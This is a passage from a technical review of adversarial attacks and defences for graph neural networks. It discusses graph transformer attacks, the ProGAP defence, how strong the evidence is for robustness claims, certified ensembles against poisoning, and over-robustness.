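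When the test nodes were hidden during training, an attack on Cora-ML reduced GPRGNN's accuracy about a quarter as much after adversarial training as after standard training. This is better evidence than the earlier results because the model had to classify nodes it had never seen.

The flaw also affects how to read the results for RUNG with adversarial training. The training raised RUNG's accuracy from 75.7% to 79.9% under a direct attack on 10% of Cora-ML's edges, and from 65.1% to 69.1% under an attack on 40%. Clean accuracy hardly changed. But Hou and colleagues followed the procedure of Xu and colleagues and trained on a graph that contained the test nodes, so part of the gain could come from memorisation.

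### Graph transformers

A graph transformer is a graph model based on attention, the mechanism that language models use to relate words to each other. Every node can draw on every other node, whether or not an edge joins them. Node $i$ gives node $j$ the weight

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{w_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{w_{ik}}},$$

where $w_{ij}$ is a score computed from the two nodes' values. Nothing in this formula depends on the edges. The model therefore needs another way to take in the graph, usually a position encoding, which is a set of numbers that describes where each node lies in it.

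These additions make gradient-based attacks harder. PGD searches over fractional edges, but many encodings are defined only for whole ones. For example, a model may have learned one vector for nodes with two links and another for nodes with three, but none for a node with 2.3. To attack such models, Foth, Gosch and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers*, replaced these parts with smooth approximations. They required each approximation to match the original model on every graph with whole edges, to change continuously between those graphs, and to add little computation. The table lists the five architectures.

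| Model | How it takes in the edges | Approximation during the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Graphormer | Learned entries for each degree and each shortest-path length | Interpolation between entries |
| SAN | Eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the graph's Laplacian matrix; separate attention for linked and unlinked pairs | Estimated change in both; attention scaled by edge strength |
| GRIT | Probabilities of random walks between nodes | None beyond fractional edges and degrees |
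| GPS | Laplacian encodings, plus averaging over neighbours | Estimated change in the encodings; messages scaled by edge strength |
| Polynormer | Attention among neighbours, followed by attention among all nodes | Attention scaled by edge strength |

For Graphormer, a node with 2.3 links gets 70% of the vector for two links and 30% of the vector for three. An edge of strength 0.01 shouldn't shorten a path as much as a full edge does, so Foth and colleagues give an edge of strength $a$ the length $1/a$. If two nodes are four steps apart, a new edge of strength 0.5 between them has a length of 2 and halves the distance. An edge of strength 0.2 has a length of 5 and leaves the distance unchanged, although it still affects the nodes' degrees.

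In models that limit attention to neighbours, the attacker multiplies each term by the strength $p_{ij}$ of the edge:

$$\tilde\alpha_{ij} = \frac{p_{ij}\,e^{w_{ij}}}{\sum_k p_{ik}\,e^{w_{ik}}}.$$

An absent edge contributes nothing, and a full edge counts as before. SAN also has a second set of weights for unlinked pairs, and for these the attacker uses $1-p_{ij}$.

The encodings in SAN and GPS are harder. The Laplacian is the matrix $L = I - D^{-1/2}AD^{-1/2}$, where $D$ is the diagonal matrix of degrees, and its eigenvectors are patterns that vary over the graph. Reversing an eigenvector's sign gives an equally valid one, and when two eigenvalues are equal there are infinitely many valid choices. Eigenvectors can also change abruptly when two eigenvalues are close. Foth and colleagues therefore compute the eigenvectors $u_i$ once, on the clean graph, and estimate how an attack changes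 them. For the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, the estimate is

$$\delta\lambda_i \approx u_i^{\top}\,\delta L\,u_i,$$

where $\delta L$ is the change in the Laplacian. A similar formula covers the eigenvectors.

#### Fake retweets

The most realistic test used models that detect fake news from retweets. Each graph is a tree with a news item at its root and the users who retweeted it as the other nodes. The attacker may only add users from other trees, without changing their features, and the result must still be a tree. Each added user represents an existing account retweeting the story, which is closer to what an outsider can do than rewriting links between strangers.

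Foth and colleagues found that changing 2% of the edges in this way could halve a model's accuracy. Halving even a perfect score leaves 50%, the expected accuracy of random guessing between the task's two classes. *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* reports an average of 131 nodes in the political-news trees and 58 in the celebrity-news trees, so a 2% budget adds about three users to a typical political tree and one to a typical celebrity tree.

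In these evasion attacks, the attacker had full access to the model. Foth and colleagues compared these direct attacks with attacks transferred from a GCN, using PR-BCD for both. On the celebrity-news trees, the direct attacks were much stronger in most cases, so a test with a GCN surrogate would have made most of the transformers look more robust than they were. Attacks transferred from other transformers did better than those from the GCN, and the best of them, chosen by checking the victim's accuracy, sometimes did more damage than the direct attack.

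The gap between direct and transferred attacks depends on the task. In CLUSTER, a set of artificial graphs with six groups of nodes each, only one node per group has a label. Attacks on every model concentrated on those six nodes. Perturbations computed on a GCN transferred well, though direct attacks were stronger except at the smallest budgets. On Reddit discussion threads, direct attacks were much stronger than transferred ones, except against SAN, where the attack transferred from the GCN did more damage.

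That exception makes SAN's other results harder to interpret. SAN was surprisingly robust on both sets of fake-news trees. But Foth and colleagues suggest that the direct attack on SAN failed on the Reddit threads because the estimated eigenvectors added noise to the gradients or made the search harder. If the same happened on the news trees, SAN may have seemed robust there partly because the attack was weak.

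On CLUSTER, all five transformers were more robust under small attack budgets than the models that pass messages only between neighbours. On the fake-news trees, a plain GCN was considerably more robust than some of the transformers. The results therefore do not show that transformers are more or less robust than older graph models in general.

#### Training transformers against these attacks

Foth and colleagues also used their attack to adversarially train Graphormer, one of the least robust models. To save computation, they reused each batch of training graphs several times and updated both the attack and the model's weights on every pass. The attack budget during training was 5% to 15% of the edges.

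The training made Graphormer much more robust on both sets of news trees, well ahead of a GCN trained the same way, which gained little. This agrees with the GPRGNN result, since attention lets a model learn which nodes to disregard, while a GCN's averaging is fixed. The test trees were not in the training data, so memorising clean graphs can't explain the improvement. However, training and testing used the same kind of attack, and a different search could still find perturbations that the training didn't cover.

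### A purification defence from 2026

*Let Prompts Bridge Defense Knowledge*, from August 2026, introduces ProGAP, which deletes suspicious edges before the graph reaches the model. It first trains an edge detector on a large graph altered by PGD, where the researchers know which edges the attack added. The detector combines a structural score with the similarity between the features of the two nodes each edge connects, and removes edges whose combined score is too low.

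To use the detector on a new graph, ProGAP keeps the detector's weights fixed and learns two "prompts", which are lists of numbers that it adds to the features of vulnerable nodes. These are mainly nodes that have few links or whose neighbours are unlike them. This avoids training a new detector for every graph.

The paper tests ProGAP with gray-box poisoning and with a white-box attack that it calls adaptive. The table gives ProGAP's accuracy, with the first three columns for the version whose detector was trained on Pubmed.

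| Network | Clean | Metattack, 25% of edges | GraD, 50% of edges | White-box poisoning | White-box evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 80.5 | 77.4 | 75.0 | 72.1 | 71.5 |
| Citeseer | 73.2 | 70.9 | 68.7 | 67.7 | 66.0 |
| Cora-ML | 82.0 | 78.6 | 75.9 | 75.6 | 73.9 |
| Pubmed | 85.3 | 83.6 | 79.1 | 84.6 | 84.0 |

An attacker with full knowledge of ProGAP appears to do little more damage than one who knows only the data. Under white-box poisoning, ProGAP also beat a plain GCN by 12 points on Cora and 22 on Citeseer. The paper concludes that ProGAP is a robust defence even when the attacker knows its architecture and training procedure.

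The white-box attack was probably too weak to support that. On Pubmed, it damaged ProGAP less than GraD did, even though GraD took no account of the defence, and it lowered the plain GCN's accuracy by only about 1.5 points. The paper doesn't state the budget, so the white-box and gray-box columns can't be compared at equal strength.

On Cora-ML, the direct attack by Mujkanovic and colleagues had cut SVD-GCN's accuracy to 24%, but under the ProGAP paper's white-box poisoning SVD-GCN kept 67.4%, slightly more than the plain GCN's 64.8%. A very small attack budget probably doesn't explain this, because the plain GCN lost about 19 points, and in tests by Hou and colleagues a loss of that size required a budget of between 10% and 20% of the edges. The attack evidently didn't exploit SVD-GCN's known weakness, so it may not have been well fitted to ProGAP either.

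GRAND's results on Cora-ML are also suspicious. It scored 27.8% under both poisoning and evasion, with almost no variation between runs, which looks more like a model that failed to train than the effect of two different attacks. The white-box comparison also leaves out HANG, GADC and GPR-GAE, three newer defences that appear in the gray-box tests, so ProGAP's white-box lead is only over older defences.

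The attack was a greedy gradient search from Mujkanovic and colleagues. The paper doesn't explain how the search gets useful gradients through the step that deletes edges. A better-fitted attack could use the detector's score as a fractional edge weight during the search and relearn the prompts on each altered graph. It would also have to find edges that pass both the structural and the similarity check. Under a 25% GraD attack on Cora, ProGAP's accuracy fell from 76.9% to 60.5% without the structural part and to 65.7% without the similarity part, so the two parts block different edges. Whether enough harmful edges pass both checks remains untested.

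## What evidence does each kind of robustness claim need?

A claim that a defence is robust may mean, from weakest to strongest, that it withstood one attack, that gray-box attackers are unlikely to break it, or that no change within the attacker's budget can break it. A single transfer test is enough to support the first claim, but no number of failed attacks can prove the third.

Suppose a researcher tests an invented defence at one budget and gets four results:

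| Evidence | Accuracy | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Attack transferred from a GCN | 78% | The defence keeps 78% accuracy under this attack |
| Attack transferred from a retrained copy of the defence | 66% | The best gray-box attack tried so far leaves 66% |
| Direct attack | 61% | Worst-case accuracy is at most 61% |
| Certificate | 40% | Worst-case accuracy is at least 40% |

The worst-case accuracy lies somewhere between 40% and 61%.

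The 78% is a sound result if the researcher names the attack, the surrogate and the budget. An operator can use it to predict what would happen if someone downloaded the attack and ran it unchanged. It isn't enough evidence to call the defence "robust to poisoning", because that claim also covers attackers who choose other edges.

A claim of robustness to gray-box attackers in general covers every surrogate they could train. The researcher should therefore try several, including a GCN, other published defences and copies of the defence under test, and report the defence's lowest accuracy under the resulting attacks. The copies need different random seeds from the victim, because a gray-box attacker wouldn't know the victim's seed. One copy may not be enough, as the attacks on Pro-GNN showed.

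Taking the lowest of several noisy results makes a defence look slightly worse than it is. If five surrogates each leave 70% accuracy on average, with a standard deviation of 2 points between runs, the lowest of five single runs will average about 67.7%. The researcher can largely avoid this by averaging over splits and seeds for each surrogate before picking the lowest. An untested surrogate could still do more damage, so the 66% is evidence for the gray-box claim but not proof.

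The direct attack disproves any claim that the defence keeps more than 61% accuracy under every permitted change. It can't show that accuracy never falls below 61%, because a better search might find a worse graph. The transferred attacks provide a check on the direct attack's strength. If the direct attack had left 70% accuracy, the researcher would have known it was too weak, because the attack transferred from the retrained copy left only 66%, which would then have been the upper bound. ProGAP's results on Pubmed had this warning sign, since the white-box attack did less damage than GraD.

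Only the certificate gives a lower bound, and it must apply to the same model, the same kind of change and the same budget. The attacks alone would leave a range from 0% to 61%. A stronger attack or a tighter certificate could narrow the remaining 21-point range.

One model is provably more robust than another only if its lower bound is above the other's upper bound. If a direct attack reduced the GCN to 38%, the defence's certified 40% would prove that the defence is more robust. If the attack reduced the GCN to 55%, the defence's 61% would suggest that the defence is more robust but would not prove it.

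The two bounds coincide for a network that ignores the graph, because changes to edges can't affect its predictions. If such a network scored 65%, the defence in the example would be provably less robust at this budget. The 40% certificate would also have no practical use against edge changes, since an operator could guarantee 65% by discarding the edges.

### How a certificate against poisoning works

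A certificate against evasion deals with one trained model, whereas a certificate against poisoning has to cover every model that training could produce from any permitted graph. In *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) avoid analysing the training by adapting a method that Levine and Feizi developed for images.

The operator assigns each edge to one of $k$ groups, trains a separate graph model on each group, and lets the $k$ models vote on every node's class. Any edge that the attacker adds or deletes belongs to only one group, so it can change only one model and one vote. Each changed vote can shrink the winner's lead by at most two. Let $n_c$ be the number of votes for the winning class $c$. The prediction can't change as long as the number of changed edges $r$ satisfies

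$$r \le \left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c' \ne c}\big(n_{c'} + \mathbf{1}[c' < c]\big)}{2} \right\rfloor.$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[c'<c]$ is 1 if the rival class has a lower number and 0 otherwise, because ties go to the lower-numbered class. Suppose 500 of 800 models vote for class 1, 210 for class 2 and 90 for other classes. The prediction then withstands $(500-210)/2 = 145$ changed edges, wherever they are in the graph. Even a unanimous vote withstands at most $k/2$ changes, which is 400 here.

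The argument works only if an edge's group doesn't depend on the other edges. Gosch, Chen and colleagues assign each edge to a group by applying a hash function, which turns any input into a fixed but random-looking number, to the features of the edge's two endpoints. Sorting the edges and putting the first ten in one group, the next ten in another and so on wouldn't work, because deleting one edge would shift all the later ones. Since the hash depends on the features, they must stay unchanged. Training must also be deterministic, so that a model whose group is unchanged always casts the same votes.

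The proof assumes nothing about what the attacker knows. An attacker who has the hash function, the seeds and all 800 models can still change only one vote per edge. The proof doesn't use a surrogate, so poor transfer can't make the result too high.

Certified accuracy at a budget $r$ is the share of test nodes that the ensemble classifies correctly and whose predictions withstand $r$ changes. The calculation treats each node separately, as if the attacker could make a different set of $r$ changes for each one. An untargeted attacker has to pick one altered graph for all nodes, so the true worst-case accuracy may be higher.

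### Certified accuracy and budgets

Splitting a sparse graph into many groups leaves few edges in each. Cora-ML has 7,981 edges, so with 800 groups each model gets about ten edges for 2,810 nodes. Gosch, Chen and colleagues found that with more than about 30 groups, a plain ensemble was less accurate than a network that ignores the edges, even without an attack.

ST-GPA adds artificial edges to each group to make up for its few real ones. It trains a model on the group's real edges, uses that model to predict every node's class, and links the pairs of nodes it most confidently places in the same class. It then trains a second model on the enlarged graph, whose predictions serve as the group's votes. Because each group's artificial edges depend only on its own real ones, changing a real edge still affects only one group's votes.

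With this addition, the ensembles were about 76% accurate before any attack. The network that ignores the edges scored 74.0% on Cora-ML, and Gosch, Chen and colleagues treat certified accuracy below that level as trivial. The useful part of the certificate therefore covers only about two percentage points. The result is still an advance, because the guaranteed accuracy exceeds what the operator could get by discarding the edges.

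The budgets are limited too. With 800 groups, no prediction can withstand more than 400 edge changes, which is 5.0% of the edges in Cora-ML but only 0.9% of those in Pubmed. More groups would raise this limit but require more computation. Finding and training on artificial edges was too slow for a citation network with 169,343 nodes. The method also relies on linked nodes being alike. In tests on artificial graphs, it began to help when 60% of the edges joined nodes of the same class, and it worked well when more than 70% did.

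The same voting scheme can protect against an attacker who changes training labels. With 80 groups, each model gets about ten of Cora-ML's 843 training labels, and a plain ensemble was only about 40% accurate without an attack. ST-GPA raised accuracy to about 80% by spreading the labels along the edges and then adding the model's most confident predictions as pseudo-labels. No prediction could withstand more than 40 label changes, or 4.7% of the training labels.

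On a two-class version of Cora-ML, ST-GPA's certified accuracy was 66.5% when the attacker could change 5% of the labels and 36.2% at 10%. An exact method for idealised, infinitely wide networks reached 68.7% and 32.6%. That method can handle only about 20 to 40 labels, so 5% means one or two changed labels. The results at 10% are also of limited use because both are below the 50% accuracy of random guessing, which no label change can affect.

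#### Groups based on nodes

*Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar vote, but one version of its PGNNCert method groups edges by node. It treats each link as two directed edges and puts all edges leaving a node in the same group. A fake account can then influence others in only one group, however many links it has. This version suits defending against the fraudster described earlier, who can open accounts but can't alter links between strangers. A changed link between existing nodes counts twice, since its two directions may be in different groups.

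With 60 groups, PGNNCert was 67.5% accurate on Cora-ML without an attack, and its certified accuracy was 58.8% for a perturbation size of 25. By the rule above, a size of 25 covers 25 fake accounts or 12 changed links. Li, Pang and colleagues also ran Metattack, which left accuracy at 67.5% after 20 changes, 66.8% after 30 and 66.1% after 40. They don't describe adapting the attack to the vote, so the Metattack results support only the claim that PGNNCert resists this version of Metattack. For a size of 25, the worst-case accuracy is between 58.8%, the certified accuracy, and 67.5%, the accuracy without an attack.

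Gosch, Chen and colleagues found that, on the same data splits, PGNNCert's certified accuracy against edge changes was always below the accuracy of a network that ignores edges. Injected nodes, such as fake accounts, can't affect such a network either if they are unlabelled, so the same comparison makes PGNNCert's guarantee against them less meaningful. The researchers also dispute PGNNCert's guarantee against feature changes in node classification. Every group contains all the nodes and their features, so one changed feature could affect every model.

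### A transferred attack on the certified ensemble

To find out how close their certificate was to the true worst case, Gosch, Chen and colleagues computed edge changes with Meta-PGD on a plain GCN, applied them to the graph and trained their ensemble of 800 models on the result. The attack hardly reduced the ensemble's accuracy.

Their first reason is that the attack was not adaptive, since it optimised the changes against a single GCN. Their second is that the partition spreads those changes over many separately trained models. They don't treat the result as evidence that the ensemble is robust beyond its certificate, and they call for attacks designed for such ensembles. This test corresponds to the 78% in the invented example, and it doesn't show whether the certificate is too cautious or the attack too weak.

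An adaptive attack is difficult because the usual gradient methods would have to differentiate through the partition and the training of hundreds of models. But an attacker who knows the hash function could at least avoid putting two changes in the same group, where together they can alter only one model. With 800 groups, 400 changes spread at random would reach only about 315 groups, while an informed attacker could reach 400.

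The groups are also independent, so an attacker could search them one at a time without gradients, by trying candidate edges and retraining that group's model after each one. Training one group on Cora-ML took about 1.9 seconds on an older consumer graphics card when ST-GPA added as many artificial edges as the graph had real ones. Trying 100 candidates in each of 800 groups would take about 42 hours. The search would be slower with more artificial edges and might not find damaging changes, but it would be a fairer test than edges chosen for a GCN.

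### Are full-knowledge attacks unrealistic?

One objection to direct attacks is that real attackers rarely have the victim's parameters. Mujkanovic and colleagues even rely on this when they argue that publishing their attacks is unlikely to help criminals much.

Whether the objection matters depends on what the paper claims. If it claims only that its defence resists gray-box attackers, the 66% from the retrained copy is the relevant figure, and the 61% may be too pessimistic. If it claims that the defence withstands any change within the budget, that includes the changes an informed attacker would make, so rejecting the direct attack as unrealistic would mean testing a weaker claim than the paper makes.

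Even a poisoning attacker with full knowledge doesn't have the victim's final weights, because they don't exist when the attacker alters the graph. A direct attack therefore still has to simulate the training. Compared with a gray-box attacker who has copied a published defence, the direct attacker's main advantage is knowing the exact settings and the random seed. The Pro-GNN experiment suggests that an attacker can make up for not knowing the seed by using several copies of the defence.

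A poisoning attacker can also do much of the damage without the victim, as GNNGuard's results under the attack made on Pro-GNN showed.

The objection is harder to dismiss for evasion, where the victim's weights are fixed and a direct attacker can use them. GNNGuard withstood the evasion attack transferred from Pro-GNN much better than a direct one. But the comparison didn't include a separately trained copy of GNNGuard as a surrogate, so it is unclear how much of the difference depends on having the victim's own weights. For RUNG, an attack transferred from a copy was only slightly weaker than a direct one.

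Protection against attackers with full knowledge can also reduce accuracy. On clean Cora-ML, APPNP, a graph model that spreads its predictions along the edges, was 85.1% accurate without partitioning, about nine points more than the certified ensembles. An operator who expects only unsophisticated attackers could reasonably prefer the more accurate model.

### Is a changed prediction always an error?

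The other objection is that a changed prediction may be correct when an attacker replaces most of a node's links. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues tested this on artificial graphs for which they could calculate each node's most likely class.

Their graphs had 1,000 nodes in two classes. Two nodes were linked with probability 0.63% if they belonged to the same class and 0.15% if they didn't, so each node had about as many same-class and different-class links as a node in Cora. A link to a node of class A therefore multiplies the odds in favour of class A by about 4.2. If we ignore features, a node with three links to class A and one to class B has odds of about 18 to 1 for class A. Adding three links to class B would make class B about four times as likely as class A.

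Informative features make a node's most likely class harder to change. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues varied how informative the features were, added new nodes to the graph and linked each one to nodes of the other class. The table gives the percentage of these new nodes whose most likely class changed. The last column uses the same budget as the original Nettack experiments.

| Best accuracy from features alone | 1 added link | 3 added links | As many as the node has | Two more than the node has |
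|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59.0% | 11.2 | 53.8 | 60.0 | 100 |
| 68.4% | 9.1 | 46.8 | 55.4 | 99.4 |
| 83.4% | 4.4 | 28.8 | 39.6 | 80.5 |
| 92.6% | 1.9 | 14.3 | 21.9 | 51.7 |
| 99.3% | 0.2 | 1.7 | 3.2 | 9.1 |

These figures are a serious problem for tests that use Nettack's original budget. When features alone gave 68.4% accuracy, that budget was enough to change the most likely class of almost every node. A prediction that stayed the same on such a graph would go against the evidence.

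Gosch, Sturm and colleagues test for over-robustness by comparing a model $f$ with the best possible classifier $g$, starting from a clean graph on which the two agree. The model is over-robust if an attack changes the prediction of $g$ but not that of $f$. If the attack changes only the prediction of $f$, the altered graph is truly adversarial. The researchers also measured how much of a model's apparent robustness went beyond the point where the most likely class changed. With weakly informative features, this share for a GCN was 30.3% under an attack that linked each node to similar nodes of the other class, and 11.4% under Nettack.

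Under this objection, therefore, a changed prediction may be acceptable, and some stable predictions that ordinary tests count as successes are mistakes. Combining the GCN with label propagation, which spreads known labels along the edges, lowered the 30.3% to 20.9% without reducing accuracy.

The same experiments partly answer the objection. The usual budgets contained truly adversarial graphs as well as graphs on which the most likely class had changed. Under strong attacks, models ranked in the same order whether or not the robustness measure took the most likely class into account, but under weak attacks the two rankings could differ considerably. This is another reason to attack each defence directly.

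The problem is much smaller when the attack budget is small. Adding one link changed the most likely class of at most 14.3% of the nodes at any level of feature quality. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* reports that a single change by Nettack misled a retrained GCN on about a third of the citation-network targets. The graphs differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that many of those errors were avoidable.

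The objection also doesn't explain most of the damage Metattack did in Zügner and Günnemann's weight-swapping experiment. The GCN trained on the altered graph did badly even on the clean graph, where every node had its original links and so its most likely class was unchanged.

Over-robustness is harder to measure on real graphs because nobody knows the process that produced them, so there is no best classifier to compare with. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues could show only that a GCN was sometimes suspiciously stable. On Cora-ML, they linked nodes to similar nodes of a single wrong class. Nodes that originally had one link typically needed more than ten of these new links before the GCN's prediction changed. They suspect that the most stable predictions are over-robust, and that the least stable quarter probably accounts for the GCN's known weakness to attack.

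Certificates can also cover changes that may justify a different prediction. A vote that withstands 145 edge changes will keep its prediction even if the attacker replaces all of a node's links. That is useful for detecting fraudulent accounts, but it would be a fault in a model that assigns people to communities, because a person who has replaced all their ties may really have moved to a different community.
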